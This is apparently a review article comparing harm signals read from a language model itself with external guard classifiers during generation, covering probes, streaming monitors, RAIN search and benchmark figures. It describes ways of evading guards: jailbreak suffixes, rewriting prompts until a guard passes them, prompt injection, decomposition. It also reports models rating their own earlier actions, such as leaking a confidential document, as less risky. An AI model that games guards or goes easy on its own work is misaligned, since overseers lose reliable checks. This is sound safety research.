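# Steering generation with a model's own harm assessment, compared with external safety classifiers

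## What is a model's own harm assessment, and how does it differ from an external classifier?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails, so many deployed systems also check for harm while the model is running. They can use an external safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or responses for harm but does not write the response. They can also get the score from the writing model itself, either by asking it whether its text is harmful or by reading the numbers it computes as it writes. Both methods produce a harm signal, which is a score or verdict on how likely a finished or partial text is to be harmful.

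Suppose a student asks how burglars worked in Victorian London. The model writes five sentences about gaslight, servants' doors and the young police force. The sixth explains how to open a kind of lock that shops still sell, and the seventh returns to the police. The question was innocent, and the other six sentences would be suitable for a schoolbook. A safeguard's response to this answer depends on much more than whether the harm signal came from inside or outside the model.

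### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ForeSight* (2026), a method for predicting harm from the very start of a response, states the procedure compactly:

yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ )

Here x is the prompt and the y's are the tokens of the response. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. The system draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. After "The burglar carried a", "lantern" might get 30 percent and "crowbar" 20 percent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. So the system draws the sentence about the lock one token at a time, perhaps thirty in all, and each token changes the probabilities for the next.

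To compute those probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state or activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own token, as the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) points out, so a safeguard can read it while the model is still writing the response. Safeguards usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict harm from hidden states.

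Once the system has drawn a token, it normally keeps it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, call such a token "fixed and unalterable". Every later draw depends on it. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, give the example of a reply to a bomb-making question that opens with "Absolutely!", after which the most coherent continuation is the harmful one. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, make the same point about partial unsafe text in general. Most chat products also show tokens as they appear, so a user may have already read a sentence by the time it is deleted.

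Even diffusion language models, which fill in a block of positions over many passes rather than writing from left to right, usually need an added mechanism to undo a risky token. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tracked the positions where one such model, LLaDA, had committed to risky tokens. In successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), 80 percent of those positions still scored as risky 32 passes later, and 72 percent did after 96 passes.

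### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Most safety classifiers score text and flag it when the score reaches a threshold that the operator picks. A false positive is harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is harmful text that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

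When a probe's threshold is set on one sample of text, its false positive rate on new text can be nearly four times the intended rate. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, set two thresholds for a probe on calibration data, then tested it on separate responses by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The threshold meant to flag 1 percent of harmless responses flagged 3.9 percent of them, and caught 89.6 percent of the harmful ones. The threshold meant to flag 5 percent flagged 19.0 percent, and caught 98.6 percent of the harmful ones.

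Harmful text is rare in real use, so at rates like these most alarms would be false. If 100 of 100,000 responses were harmful, the probe at the stricter of the two settings would catch about 90 of them and raise roughly 3,900 false alarms, or about 43 for every harmful response caught. This is presumably why operators often set thresholds according to how many alarms they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a safeguard built at Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds at which their early classifiers would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

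Moving the line between safe and unsafe also changes what counts as harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a family of external classifiers, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both modes as F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On one set of prompts, the largest generative version scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On another set, the same model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The better mode differed because the people who labelled the two sets drew the line in different places.

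### Whose assessment it is

The idea of asking the generator goes back at least to Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. They gave language models a piece of generated text followed by a question such as whether the text contained a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

p(threat | text) = p(Yes) / ( p(Yes) + p(No) )

The smallest model did no better than chance, while GPT2-XL averaged 72.7 percent accuracy over six attributes and the largest T5 model averaged 87.3 percent. These figures measure agreement with the scores of Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater that makes errors of its own. Schick and colleagues recognized that this kind of diagnosis needs a finished text, and went on to use the same ability to lower the probability of offensive words during writing.

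A year later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used self-criticism in training. In *Constitutional AI*, they had a model answer harmful prompts, criticise its answers against a written principle, and revise them. They trained first on the revisions, then on a model's own judgements of which of two answers was better. They also reported that models became markedly better at identifying harm as they became more capable. Li and colleagues inferred that if a model can label its own harmful output well enough to supply training data, a system might skip the training and use those labels while the model writes. The evidence supports the claim that the labels are often right, but not Li and colleagues' stronger claim that models are "aware" that their outputs are inappropriate.

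A model can write a sentence it would label harmful because writing and judging are different tasks with different inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that checking safety may be easier once some tokens exist, and a small experiment by Phute and colleagues is consistent with this. They had Llama 2 classify 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses of its own. The model flagged 42 percent of the harmless responses, including one on how to open a spreadsheet, when the question about harm came before the text, but only 9 percent when it came after.

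Self-evaluation of this kind is close to using an external classifier that shares the generator's weights. In that experiment, a fresh copy of the model read the response as plain text, with no access to the computation that had produced it. The same copy could judge text from any source. Llama 2 also judged GPT-3.5's responses, and it flagged 38 percent of the harmless ones even with the question placed last.

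A model's hidden states hold information that no outside reader of the text receives, but a probe that reads them has to learn from labels that come from elsewhere. In *ForeSight*, an external evaluator labels each finished response as harmful or not, and the predictor learns to match those labels. "The model's own assessment" is therefore a fair name for a verdict the model states, but a somewhat generous one for a probe's score, which applies the evaluator's standard to the model's hidden states.

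The two can also disagree. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examined language-model safety classifiers using pairs of records of an AI agent's actions, one safe and one unsafe. When the records differed in how the agent used its tools, the classifiers' stated output did not distinguish them, but the researchers could tell them apart from the classifiers' hidden states. A model's compliance also doesn't mean that it assessed a request as safe. *HARC* (2026) found that the patterns that track harmfulness and refusal point in clearly different directions in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal pattern whether or not the harm pattern is present.

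### When the signal arrives and what the system does with it

People often treat "external" as if it meant "after the fact". Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, contrast probes, which can stop a response midway, with external guardrails "that must wait for complete responses". Some must. Qwen3Guard comes in one version that judges complete text and another that scores every token as it arrives, and the classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe checks tokens in batches during writing. Timing is a separate choice. Post-hoc screening scores a response once it is complete, and streaming detection scores it repeatedly while the model is still writing. (A system can also screen the prompt before any writing starts, which would do nothing about the burglary answer.)

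Checking a response after it is finished and checking it during generation both have drawbacks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a streaming classifier, notes that a post-hoc verdict may come after the user has read the harmful part, while holding back the whole response loses the speed of streaming. But the opening of a response is often ambiguous. "Burglars usually began with the lock" could lead to a museum caption or a burglary manual. Repeated checks also give a detector more chances to be wrong. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Kelp, a detector that reads hidden states, on responses by Qwen3-8B. Kelp wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of safe responses when it scored them whole and 7.5 percent when any token could trigger the alarm.

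Much of this doesn't show up in ordinary test data. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a classifier can score well by reacting to the question or the first few words. That method fails on the student's question.

After the harm assessment, a system can block the response, resample (draw another answer), rewind (delete recent tokens and continue from an earlier point), or edit the hidden states, the token probabilities or the finished text. Researchers call an edit steering when it happens during generation. The same signal can lead to different actions. For example, Guan and colleagues used probe scores both to block finished responses and to trigger corrected ones. The systems below combine these choices in different ways. They include two not mentioned earlier, *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness*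 (2025), in which a model scores several of its own answers, and the rollback system in *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| System | Whose assessment | When | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, generative version | another model's | after completion | operator decides |
| Cunningham and colleagues, classifier reading prompt and response | another model's | during writing | block |
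| Hu and colleagues | another model's | during writing | rewind |
| Phute and colleagues | the generator's, in words | after completion | block |
| *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* | the generator's | after completion | choose among several answers |
| Li and colleagues | the generator's, in words | during writing | rewind |
| Garg and colleagues | the generator's, from hidden states | during writing | edit hidden states |

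Suppose each of these designs detects the sentence about the lock in the burglary answer. A post-hoc classifier that blocks will replace all seven sentences with a refusal, so the student, whose question was harmless, learns nothing. The result is the same for the student whether the verdict came from Qwen3Guard or from the generator itself. Sampling several answers may produce one that doesn't discuss modern locks, and the student then gets a complete reply. Otherwise, the self-consciousness design returns a preset safe response.

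If a classifier blocks a response while the model is still writing it, the user keeps the opening. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) proposes running an external classifier at each sentence boundary and stopping once the score passes the threshold. In the student's case, the sixth sentence would trigger the stop, so the student would keep the five sentences of history but not get the seventh. The student would also see the sixth if the interface displays each sentence before its check is done.

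Rewinding can save more text. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the system hid the newest 40 tokens from the user, enough to hold an ordinary sentence. When an external classifier raised an alarm, the system deleted those tokens and wrote a replacement that began with the generator's self-criticism. This design uses both kinds of assessment, and a student may see an apology in the middle of a history lesson. Zhang and colleagues instead train the generator to emit a special reset token, which discards everything before it, including good sentences. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) argues that this wastes a lot of text when the problem appears late, and has the model state how many tokens to delete.

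Editing is the least visible intervention. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses a trained classifier to rule out risky tokens before sampling, so the sixth sentence would continue differently. Garg and colleagues intervene a step earlier. When a token's hidden state is closest to a pattern common in harmful responses, their system rotates it towards a nearby harmless pattern, which changes the next token. The student would see seven sentences about Victorian burglary and no sign of a safeguard. The student would also see no sign of it if the system mistakenly distorted a harmless sentence about the servants' doors, though the system records every edit for auditors.

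## How do external classifiers check a response?

Most external classifiers are themselves language models, called guard models, whose only task is to read a conversation and return a verdict. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta established this approach in *Llama Guard*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on prompts containing a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and after "unsafe" it adds a code for each category violated. Operators can use the probability of that first token as a score. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the reply suggests stealing one from a zoo. The model classifies the question as safe and the reply as unsafe, under the category of criminal planning.

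A model trained on one policy could memorise it and ignore the list of categories in the form. To discourage this, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated categories from a training example and changed the correct answer to "safe". The model then had to rely on the list, so an operator could swap in a different policy without retraining. They trained the model on 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a small dataset by later standards.

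Llama Guard is no longer current, but its successors keep its basic form. Artificial Analysis' comparison of current guards, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, includes three families that take the operator's own policy or criteria with each request: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. Some guards also write out their reasoning before they answer. NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B has a reasoning mode and a fast mode for standard categories.

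Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes with a fixed policy, learned from 1.19 million examples. It has a verdict between "safe" and "unsafe", called "controversial". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers trained one set of models that tended to flag borderline text and another that tended to pass it, and applied this label wherever the two disagreed. The label therefore marks text whose verdict depends on how strict the classifier is.

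### Holding text back or showing it

When a guard needs the finished response, a longer answer means the operator must hold text back, or show it unchecked, for longer. Suppose the burglary answer has seven sentences of thirty tokens each, and the model writes thirty tokens a second. If the operator holds the text back, the student sees an empty screen for seven seconds plus the time the guard takes. If the operator shows the text as it appears, the sentence about the lock is complete after six seconds and stays visible until the guard has checked the whole answer. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls this period the exposure window. It's short here, but a harmful sentence at the start of a two-minute answer would stay visible for about two minutes.

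An operator can shorten the window by running the same guard repeatedly on the unfinished text. The Qwen3Guard developers simulated this by resubmitting the whole response so far after every 32 new tokens. For a 320-token response, the guard would read 1,760 tokens in total, and the amount of rereading grows with length. The bigger problem is that guards trained on complete responses are much less accurate on fragments.

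### A classifier trained on unfinished text

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured this loss and built a detector to avoid it. A classifier trained only on complete responses doesn't learn how to judge a fragment such as "Burglars usually began with", which doesn't yet show whether the response will be harmful. Checking at every token also raises the false positive rate, as it did for Kelp.

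A developer needs labels for parts of a response, not just the whole, to train a classifier on partial responses. Li, Sheng and colleagues therefore built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses. They took responses from an existing dataset, WildGuard, and generated additional harmful ones with a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. They used a vote among three automatic moderators to judge whether each new response was harmful. A language model then labelled every sentence, and the researchers discarded responses whose sentence labels contradicted the overall label.

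The last step used a grammatical rule to turn sentence labels into word labels. In a harmful sentence, every noun, verb, adjective or similar content word was labelled "harmful", while words such as "the" and "of" were not. In the burglary answer, "door" would be labelled harmless in the sentence about servants' doors but harmful if it appeared in the one about the lock. The rule is crude, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss subtler kinds of harm. They chose it over two alternatives. One marked words to which an uncensored model gave a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did, and the other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the text was harmless. A detector trained on the grammar-based labels scored 97.9, against 89.9 and 92.8 for the alternatives. But these scores measure how well the detectors classified whole responses, so they don't show that the word labels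 are right.

The resulting detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, is a Qwen2.5 model with two added classifiers. One scores each token using only the prompt and the text so far. The other scores the complete response from its last token, and exists only during training. The training loss has three parts:

L = α·L_token + (1 − α)·L_response + β·L_logic

The first two penalise wrong labels for tokens and for responses. The third penalises a particular inconsistency between them:

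L_logic = −log(1 − r + r·m)

Here r is the harm score for the whole response and m is the highest harm score of any token in it. If r is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the penalty is about 1.66. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.09. A model that gives a response a high harm score must therefore also give at least one of its tokens a high score to avoid a large penalty. The rule works in one direction only, because when r is zero the penalty is zero whatever the token scores are. In the largest monitor, adding this penalty raised the share of harmful responses caught from 92.4 to 97.2 percent, but lowered the share of harmless responses passed from 99.3 to 97.7 percent.

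The monitor stops the response once it has flagged a set number of tokens, which was four in the main tests. Raising this number reduces false alarms but lets more harmful responses through. The table compares the monitor with ordinary classifiers built on the same Qwen2.5 models. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

| Model size | Ordinary classifier, complete responses | Ordinary classifier, partial responses | Streaming Content Monitor, partial responses |
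|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

On partial text, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier caught 98.4 percent of harmful responses but also flagged 37 percent of harmless ones, up from 7 percent when it read them whole. The researchers had instead expected an ordinary classifier to stop harmful text late, since it judges better with more to read. The monitor of the same size flagged 2 percent of harmless responses. Its advantage over full-response detection is less meaningful, because the ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier did worse than the smaller ones even on complete text.

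On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after reading 18 percent of their tokens. It caught about half within the first tenth and more than 80 percent within the first three tenths. The data made early detection easier than it would be for the student's question, because the monitor also reads the prompt, and only 160 of FineHarm's 12,837 harmful responses answered a harmless prompt. The monitor couldn't rely on the prompt alone, since FineHarm also has 6,091 harmless responses to harmful prompts. But many of those are probably refusals, which are usually recognisable from their opening words.

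### Detecting harm or forecasting it

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every token safe, controversial or unsafe, using two small classifiers attached to its final layer, one for the prompt and one for the response. It stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't need to reprocess the text at each step. It flags text only after two consecutive tokens are labeled controversial or unsafe, which filters out isolated errors. Its developers report that its F1 score is about two points lower on average than that of the version that processes complete text.

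To train it, they had to find the token at which each harmful response turned harmful. They cut the response off at each token and had several models continue it many times from there. A token became a candidate if at least 85 percent of the continuations were controversial or unsafe. A large language model then read only the text up to that token and judged whether it was already unsafe. They labeled the first token to pass both tests, and every token after it, as harmful. These labels are less precise than FineHarm's in one respect, because harmless text that comes after harmful text is also labeled harmful. In the burglary answer, the seventh sentence, about the police, would be labeled harmful because it follows the sixth.

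Kavumba and colleagues call this approach boundary detection and propose forecasting instead. Their classifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the response is likely to become:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[ harm(x, y₁…yₜ + continuation) ]

As before, x is the prompt and the y's are tokens of the response. E is the average over plausible continuations. To build training targets, the researchers sampled sixteen continuations of a partial response, four from each of four models, and scored the results with Qwen3Guard. If twelve were fully harmful and four harmless, the target would be 0.75.

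Both methods sample continuations, but they differ in whether the text so far must itself be harmful. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". Nearly every continuation may be dangerous, so a forecaster should give this text a high score, but a boundary detector may still call it safe because it contains no instructions yet. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use a third kind of target, which gives every partial text the label of the finished response. This would mark even an opening "The" as harmful whenever the response later becomes harmful.

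An early warning can prevent exposure to harmful text altogether, but it could cause more false alarms because it concerns text that the model hasn't written and might never write. In the main comparison, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard had about the same false alarm rate as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard of the same size in strict mode. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the harmless responses in XSTest-Resp, which were chosen because they resemble harmful ones, and Qwen3Guard flagged 4.6 percent. At the next size down, StreamGuard flagged more of them, 6.0 percent against 4.9 percent for a slightly larger Qwen3Guard model.

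StreamGuard also flagged harm somewhat sooner than Qwen3Guard. On 813 harmful responses in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, StreamGuard flagged the response by the end of that sentence 92.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for Qwen3Guard. It missed 4.9 percent of the responses entirely, while Qwen3Guard missed 7.9 percent. But in 91 percent of these responses the marked sentence was the first one, and a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The test therefore gives little evidence about how well either model handles a response that turns harmful later, such as in its sixth sentence. StreamGuard's training has the same limitation, because all the harmful responses in its data came from harmful prompts.

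A forecast also depends on which models write the continuations it averages. A classifier built with continuations from Llama 3 8B alone warned on time in 93.8 percent of cases, compared with 85.9 percent for one built with Qwen2.5 7B alone. If a model often refuses midway, its continuations make a partial response look safer than it would be if a less cautious model continued it.

### Which words drive the verdict

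An alarm at a given token shows when the score crossed the threshold, which isn't necessarily where the harmful words are. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, which can trace its verdict back to individual words. It estimates how likely the text is given each label, whereas an ordinary guard estimates how likely the label is given the text. It uses LLaDA, the diffusion model from the previous section, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a passage.

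The system hides about 15 percent of the tokens in a response and supplies the label "unsafe". It records the probability that the model assigns to the words it has hidden, then does the same with the label "safe". Averaged over several random selections of tokens, this gives a score:

s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. The system measures a word's contribution to the verdict by masking the word and calculating how much the score s drops.

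Lek and colleagues tested this by rewriting harmful prompts. Their system masked the most influential tokens and had the model fill the gaps under the label "safe". "Describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became a request to describe the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". They set five limits on how many tokens the system could replace, and 37.6 percent of rewritten prompts passed as safe under the smallest limit and 60.7 percent under the largest. When the system chose the tokens by attention, a common but indirect measure of which words influence a model's output, the figures were 21.3 and 53.0 percent.

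Masking finds words that matter to the verdict, particularly when the system can change only a few. It is less clear that a person would call those words harmful, because another guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged each rewrite. Success also varied from 99 percent on one set of prompts to 17 percent on another. The experiment didn't cover responses, and the method takes a lot of computation. At the default settings, one score takes six reconstructions of the text, so testing every word in a thirty-token sentence would take about 180 more. The method seems better suited to reviewing a disputed refusal than to checking every token as it appears.

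### How accurate are current guards?

Accuracy here means both recall, the share of harmful text a guard catches, and specificity, the share of harmless text it lets through. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, measured both, along with latency, for guards from several developers. It worked "in partnership with NVIDIA", which makes several of the guards in the comparison, though it says it conducted the analysis independently. Each guard classified the same 7,232 prompts. Some caught more harmful prompts but blocked more harmless ones, while others did the opposite, and Artificial Analysis concluded that no single guard is best for every use. It didn't test the guards on responses, so its results don't establish how well they check what a model writes.

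Many of the figures for responses come from developers testing their own guard against others. Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with twelve other guards on three sets of prompts and three sets of responses. They measured specificity separately, on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The table shows six of the thirteen guards.

| Guard model | Average F1, prompts and responses | Specificity on harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
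|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7 | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8 | 93.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 80.2% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.2 | 80.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 77.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 87.9% |

The order at the top is uncertain because LLaDA-Guard leads WildGuard by less than a tenth of a point, and Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, which lowers its score on datasets with more permissive labels. The specificity column is more informative, because guards with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how often they flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026) found the same with a different guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, which came within one F1 point of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard but flagged 9.8 percent of harmless items, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

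Another experiment by Lek and colleagues suggests that the prompt can affect how these guards judge a response. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a harmless prompt, then with a harmful one. A guard that judged only the response would return the same verdict both times. The additional share of responses flagged with the harmful prompt was 42 percent for Qwen3Guard, 31 percent for WildGuard, 13 percent for Llama Guard 4 and 6 percent for LLaDA-Guard. Results for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate forms for prompts and responses, barely changed. A harmless prompt might also make a harmful response look safer, which would be a problem in the burglary case, but the experiment didn't test this.

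Recall also depends on the kind of misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) allowed each guard to flag at most 10 percent of harmless records. On decomposition, which generally means splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 83 percent of cases and Qwen3Guard caught 69 percent. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's own policy raised its recall to about 89 percent. On injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, Llama Guard 4 with its usual policy caught 49 percent and Qwen3Guard caught 24 percent.

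Latency figures are harder to compare because they depend on server settings. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds for its own guard, the fastest of fifteen, but the same model took 32.75 milliseconds with different settings. For streaming, it is more useful to compare a guard's speed with the generator's. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision across several streaming guards. The slowest took 97 percent of the time Llama 3 8B needs to write one token, and about a tenth of the time the 70-billion-parameter version needs. A guard can therefore usually finish its check before the next token appears, although the operator still has to pay for a second model.

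### What a separate classifier offers

An external guard needs only text, so a company can use one even if it rents its language model through an online interface and can't read the hidden states or retrain the model. It can also replace the guard when a new kind of misuse appears, without changing the generator. Li, Sheng and colleagues add that a company can train its guard on harmful examples from its own service, following its own rules.

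The training data can also be reused across models. Kavumba and colleagues attached their forecasts to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, then used them to train guards based on Gemma and Qwen. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma guard scored 81.3 on responses, close to the 81.9 of the original 8-billion-parameter guard. A probe, by contrast, reads one model's hidden states, so its developer may have to retrain it when that model changes.

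A guard that can take any model's output as input may still classify some models' responses less accurately than others'. Lek and colleagues cite earlier evidence that guards become overconfident on responses from unfamiliar models, so an operator who changes the generator should test the guard again.

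## Can a model's stated verdict steer its own writing?

Li and colleagues introduced the approach of searching for safe text with the model's own stated verdict, aiming to avoid the second model that an external guard requires. Their method, RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference), has the generator propose a few words, prompts it to judge whether the text so far is harmful, and uses the answers to decide which words to keep. RAIN needs no training or labelled examples, so in principle it works with any model that can answer a question about a passage.

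### How RAIN chooses the next few words

RAIN builds a response out of short runs of tokens, which the paper calls token sets. Suppose the answer about Victorian burglars has reached the end of its fifth sentence. The generator samples several continuations, perhaps "Most locks of the period" and "To open one of these", and the system records how probable each one was. It then repeats four steps:

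1. Choose a candidate, using a score that combines its past verdicts with a bonus for candidates the search has rarely tried. If the candidate already has continuations of its own, choose among those in the same way until the branch ends.
2. Ask the generator whether the text up to that point is harmful.
3. Use the verdict to update the value of every run of tokens along the branch.
4. Sample new continuations at the end of the branch, then rewind to the end of the fifth sentence.

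After a minimum number of rounds, the search stops when the most visited candidate has a high enough value or when the rounds run out. The system then adds the most visited candidate to the response and starts a new search from there. It rewinds only within the search, so text it has added stays, whereas the trained reset tokens mentioned earlier discard text the model has already written.

The verdict in step 2 comes from a multiple-choice question with two options, harmless (scored +1) and harmful (scored −1). Language models sometimes favour an option because of its letter, so RAIN runs the question twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and averages the scores to cancel this bias. A model that picks A both times gets one +1 and one −1, which average to 0.

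A candidate's value is the average verdict on all the texts that begin with it. In the paper's example, a verdict of −1 on "To rob a bank" also lowers the value of "To rob". So once the continuations of "To open one of these" score badly, the search can turn away from that phrase, even though it contains no instructions yet.

The score in step 1 adapts PUCT, a rule best known from game-playing programs:

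score = v + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the candidate's value, p is the probability the generator gave it, and n is the number of times the search has visited it. N is the total number of visits to all candidates at that point, and c sets the size of the bonus. Li and colleagues used c = 2.

Take two candidates that the search has visited once each, so that N is 2. The first has probability 0.6 and value −1, and the second has probability 0.3 and value +1:

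first: −1 + 2 × 0.6 × √2 / 2 ≈ −0.15

second: 1 + 2 × 0.3 × √2 / 2 ≈ 1.42

The search picks the second candidate, although the generator was twice as likely to write the first. If the second candidate's verdicts stayed at +1, the search would pick it twelve times in a row before the bonus sent it back to the first. Returning to the first candidate is useful because its earlier verdict may have been wrong.

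RAIN also spreads each verdict to similar candidates that the search did not try, so a bad verdict on one phrasing lowers the value of a near-synonym. It measures similarity with Sentence-BERT, a small separate model, so the paper's description of the ability as "entirely self-contained" is a little too strong. Spreading verdicts matters less than the rest of the method. When Li and colleagues removed this step, the success rate of an automated attack on LLaMA-2-chat 13B rose only from 19 to 22 percent.

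### What the search gained and what it cost

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. GPT-4 judged the answers, and a small panel of people gave similar ratings to one model's answers. They compared RAIN with a simpler use of the same verdict, in which the model writes 500 complete answers and picks the one it rates best. The table gives the share of harmless answers under each method and, in the last column, how often the model's verdicts on harm agreed with GPT-4's.

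| Model | One ordinary answer | Model's pick of 500 | RAIN | Accuracy of the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

On LLaMA 30B, RAIN removed about five sixths of the harmful answers and took 4.36 times as long as ordinary writing. At that rate, the seven-second burglary answer from the earlier example would take about thirty seconds. Picking from 500 sampled answers takes 500 times as long as ordinary writing, and it removed only a third of the harmful answers. Li and colleagues think random sampling does worse because it can't cover the huge number of possible answers, while RAIN uses each verdict to direct the next attempt.

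The slowdown was smaller for LLaMA-2 70B, which took 3.78 times as long as normal. On their code page, Li and colleagues observe that the overhead shrinks as models get larger and safer, presumably because early candidates pass more often and the search can stop sooner. Larger models also remained as helpful as before, while smaller ones became slightly less helpful.

The method can also target qualities other than harm. With a question about truth instead, RAIN raised LLaMA-2-chat 13B's share of truthful answers from 69.2 to 74.1 percent. RAIN also made an attack that appends a computer-optimised string of gibberish to a harmful request less effective. The attack's success rate fell from 94 to 19 percent on Vicuna 33B, but only from 86 to 72 percent on Vicuna 7B. The attacker had optimised those strings against ordinary generation without RAIN, and Li and colleagues make no claim about attacks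 designed to defeat RAIN.

### Why a weak verdict can help, and when it can't

The verdict's accuracy rises steeply with model size, from 60 percent for LLaMA 13B to 84 percent for LLaMA 65B and 98 percent for LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues argue that any accuracy better than guessing gives the search an advantage. This is true to an extent, because the search pools many verdicts before it selects a candidate.

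Suppose the search takes the majority of five verdicts, and their errors are independent. If each verdict is right 81 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. Accuracy would rise from 60 to 68 percent for a weaker model, and only from 52 to 54 percent for one near chance. Getting from 52 to 95 percent would take about 1,700 verdicts for each choice.

Real errors aren't independent. If a model mistakes instructions for opening a lock for a piece of social history, it will probably do so for every continuation of the sentence, and averaging will make the wrong value look more reliable. The experiment with 500 answers provides some evidence of this. If LLaMA 30B's verdicts were right 81 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, its errors were random, and every question drew harmful answers equally often, about 95 percent of the answers it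 called harmless would really be harmless. The measured figure was 88.1 percent. Either the errors cluster, or some questions draw almost nothing but harmful answers, which leaves few harmless ones to select. RAIN partly remedies the second problem by sampling an extra candidate when the existing ones are all bad and all alike.

The 7B results are harder to explain. The models' verdicts were close to chance, and choosing among 500 answers barely helped, yet RAIN still improved each model by about five points. The search may have benefited from the verdicts' two-point edge over chance. It's also possible that it changed the text in ways largely unrelated to the verdict, for example by favouring more probable continuations. The paper's ablations removed parts of the search but kept the verdict, so distinguishing these explanations would require a run with random verdicts.

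An operator who suspects shared errors can combine the model's verdict with another assessment. *SafeLLM* (2025), a method for making models unlearn harmful outputs, scores partial text with a weighted average of an external classifier's score and the model's answer to a RAIN-style question. Averaging them helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

### Where the question goes in the conversation

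Where the question appears in the conversation matters more than how it is worded. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate the risk or correctness of code and of actions taken through software tools. The material appeared either in a new conversation, as something a user had pasted in, or as the model's own earlier turn, followed by the request for a rating.

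The models were more lenient in the second format. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a new conversation, but 0 when asked as a follow-up. Neither just telling a model "you wrote this" nor giving it more room to reason had much effect.

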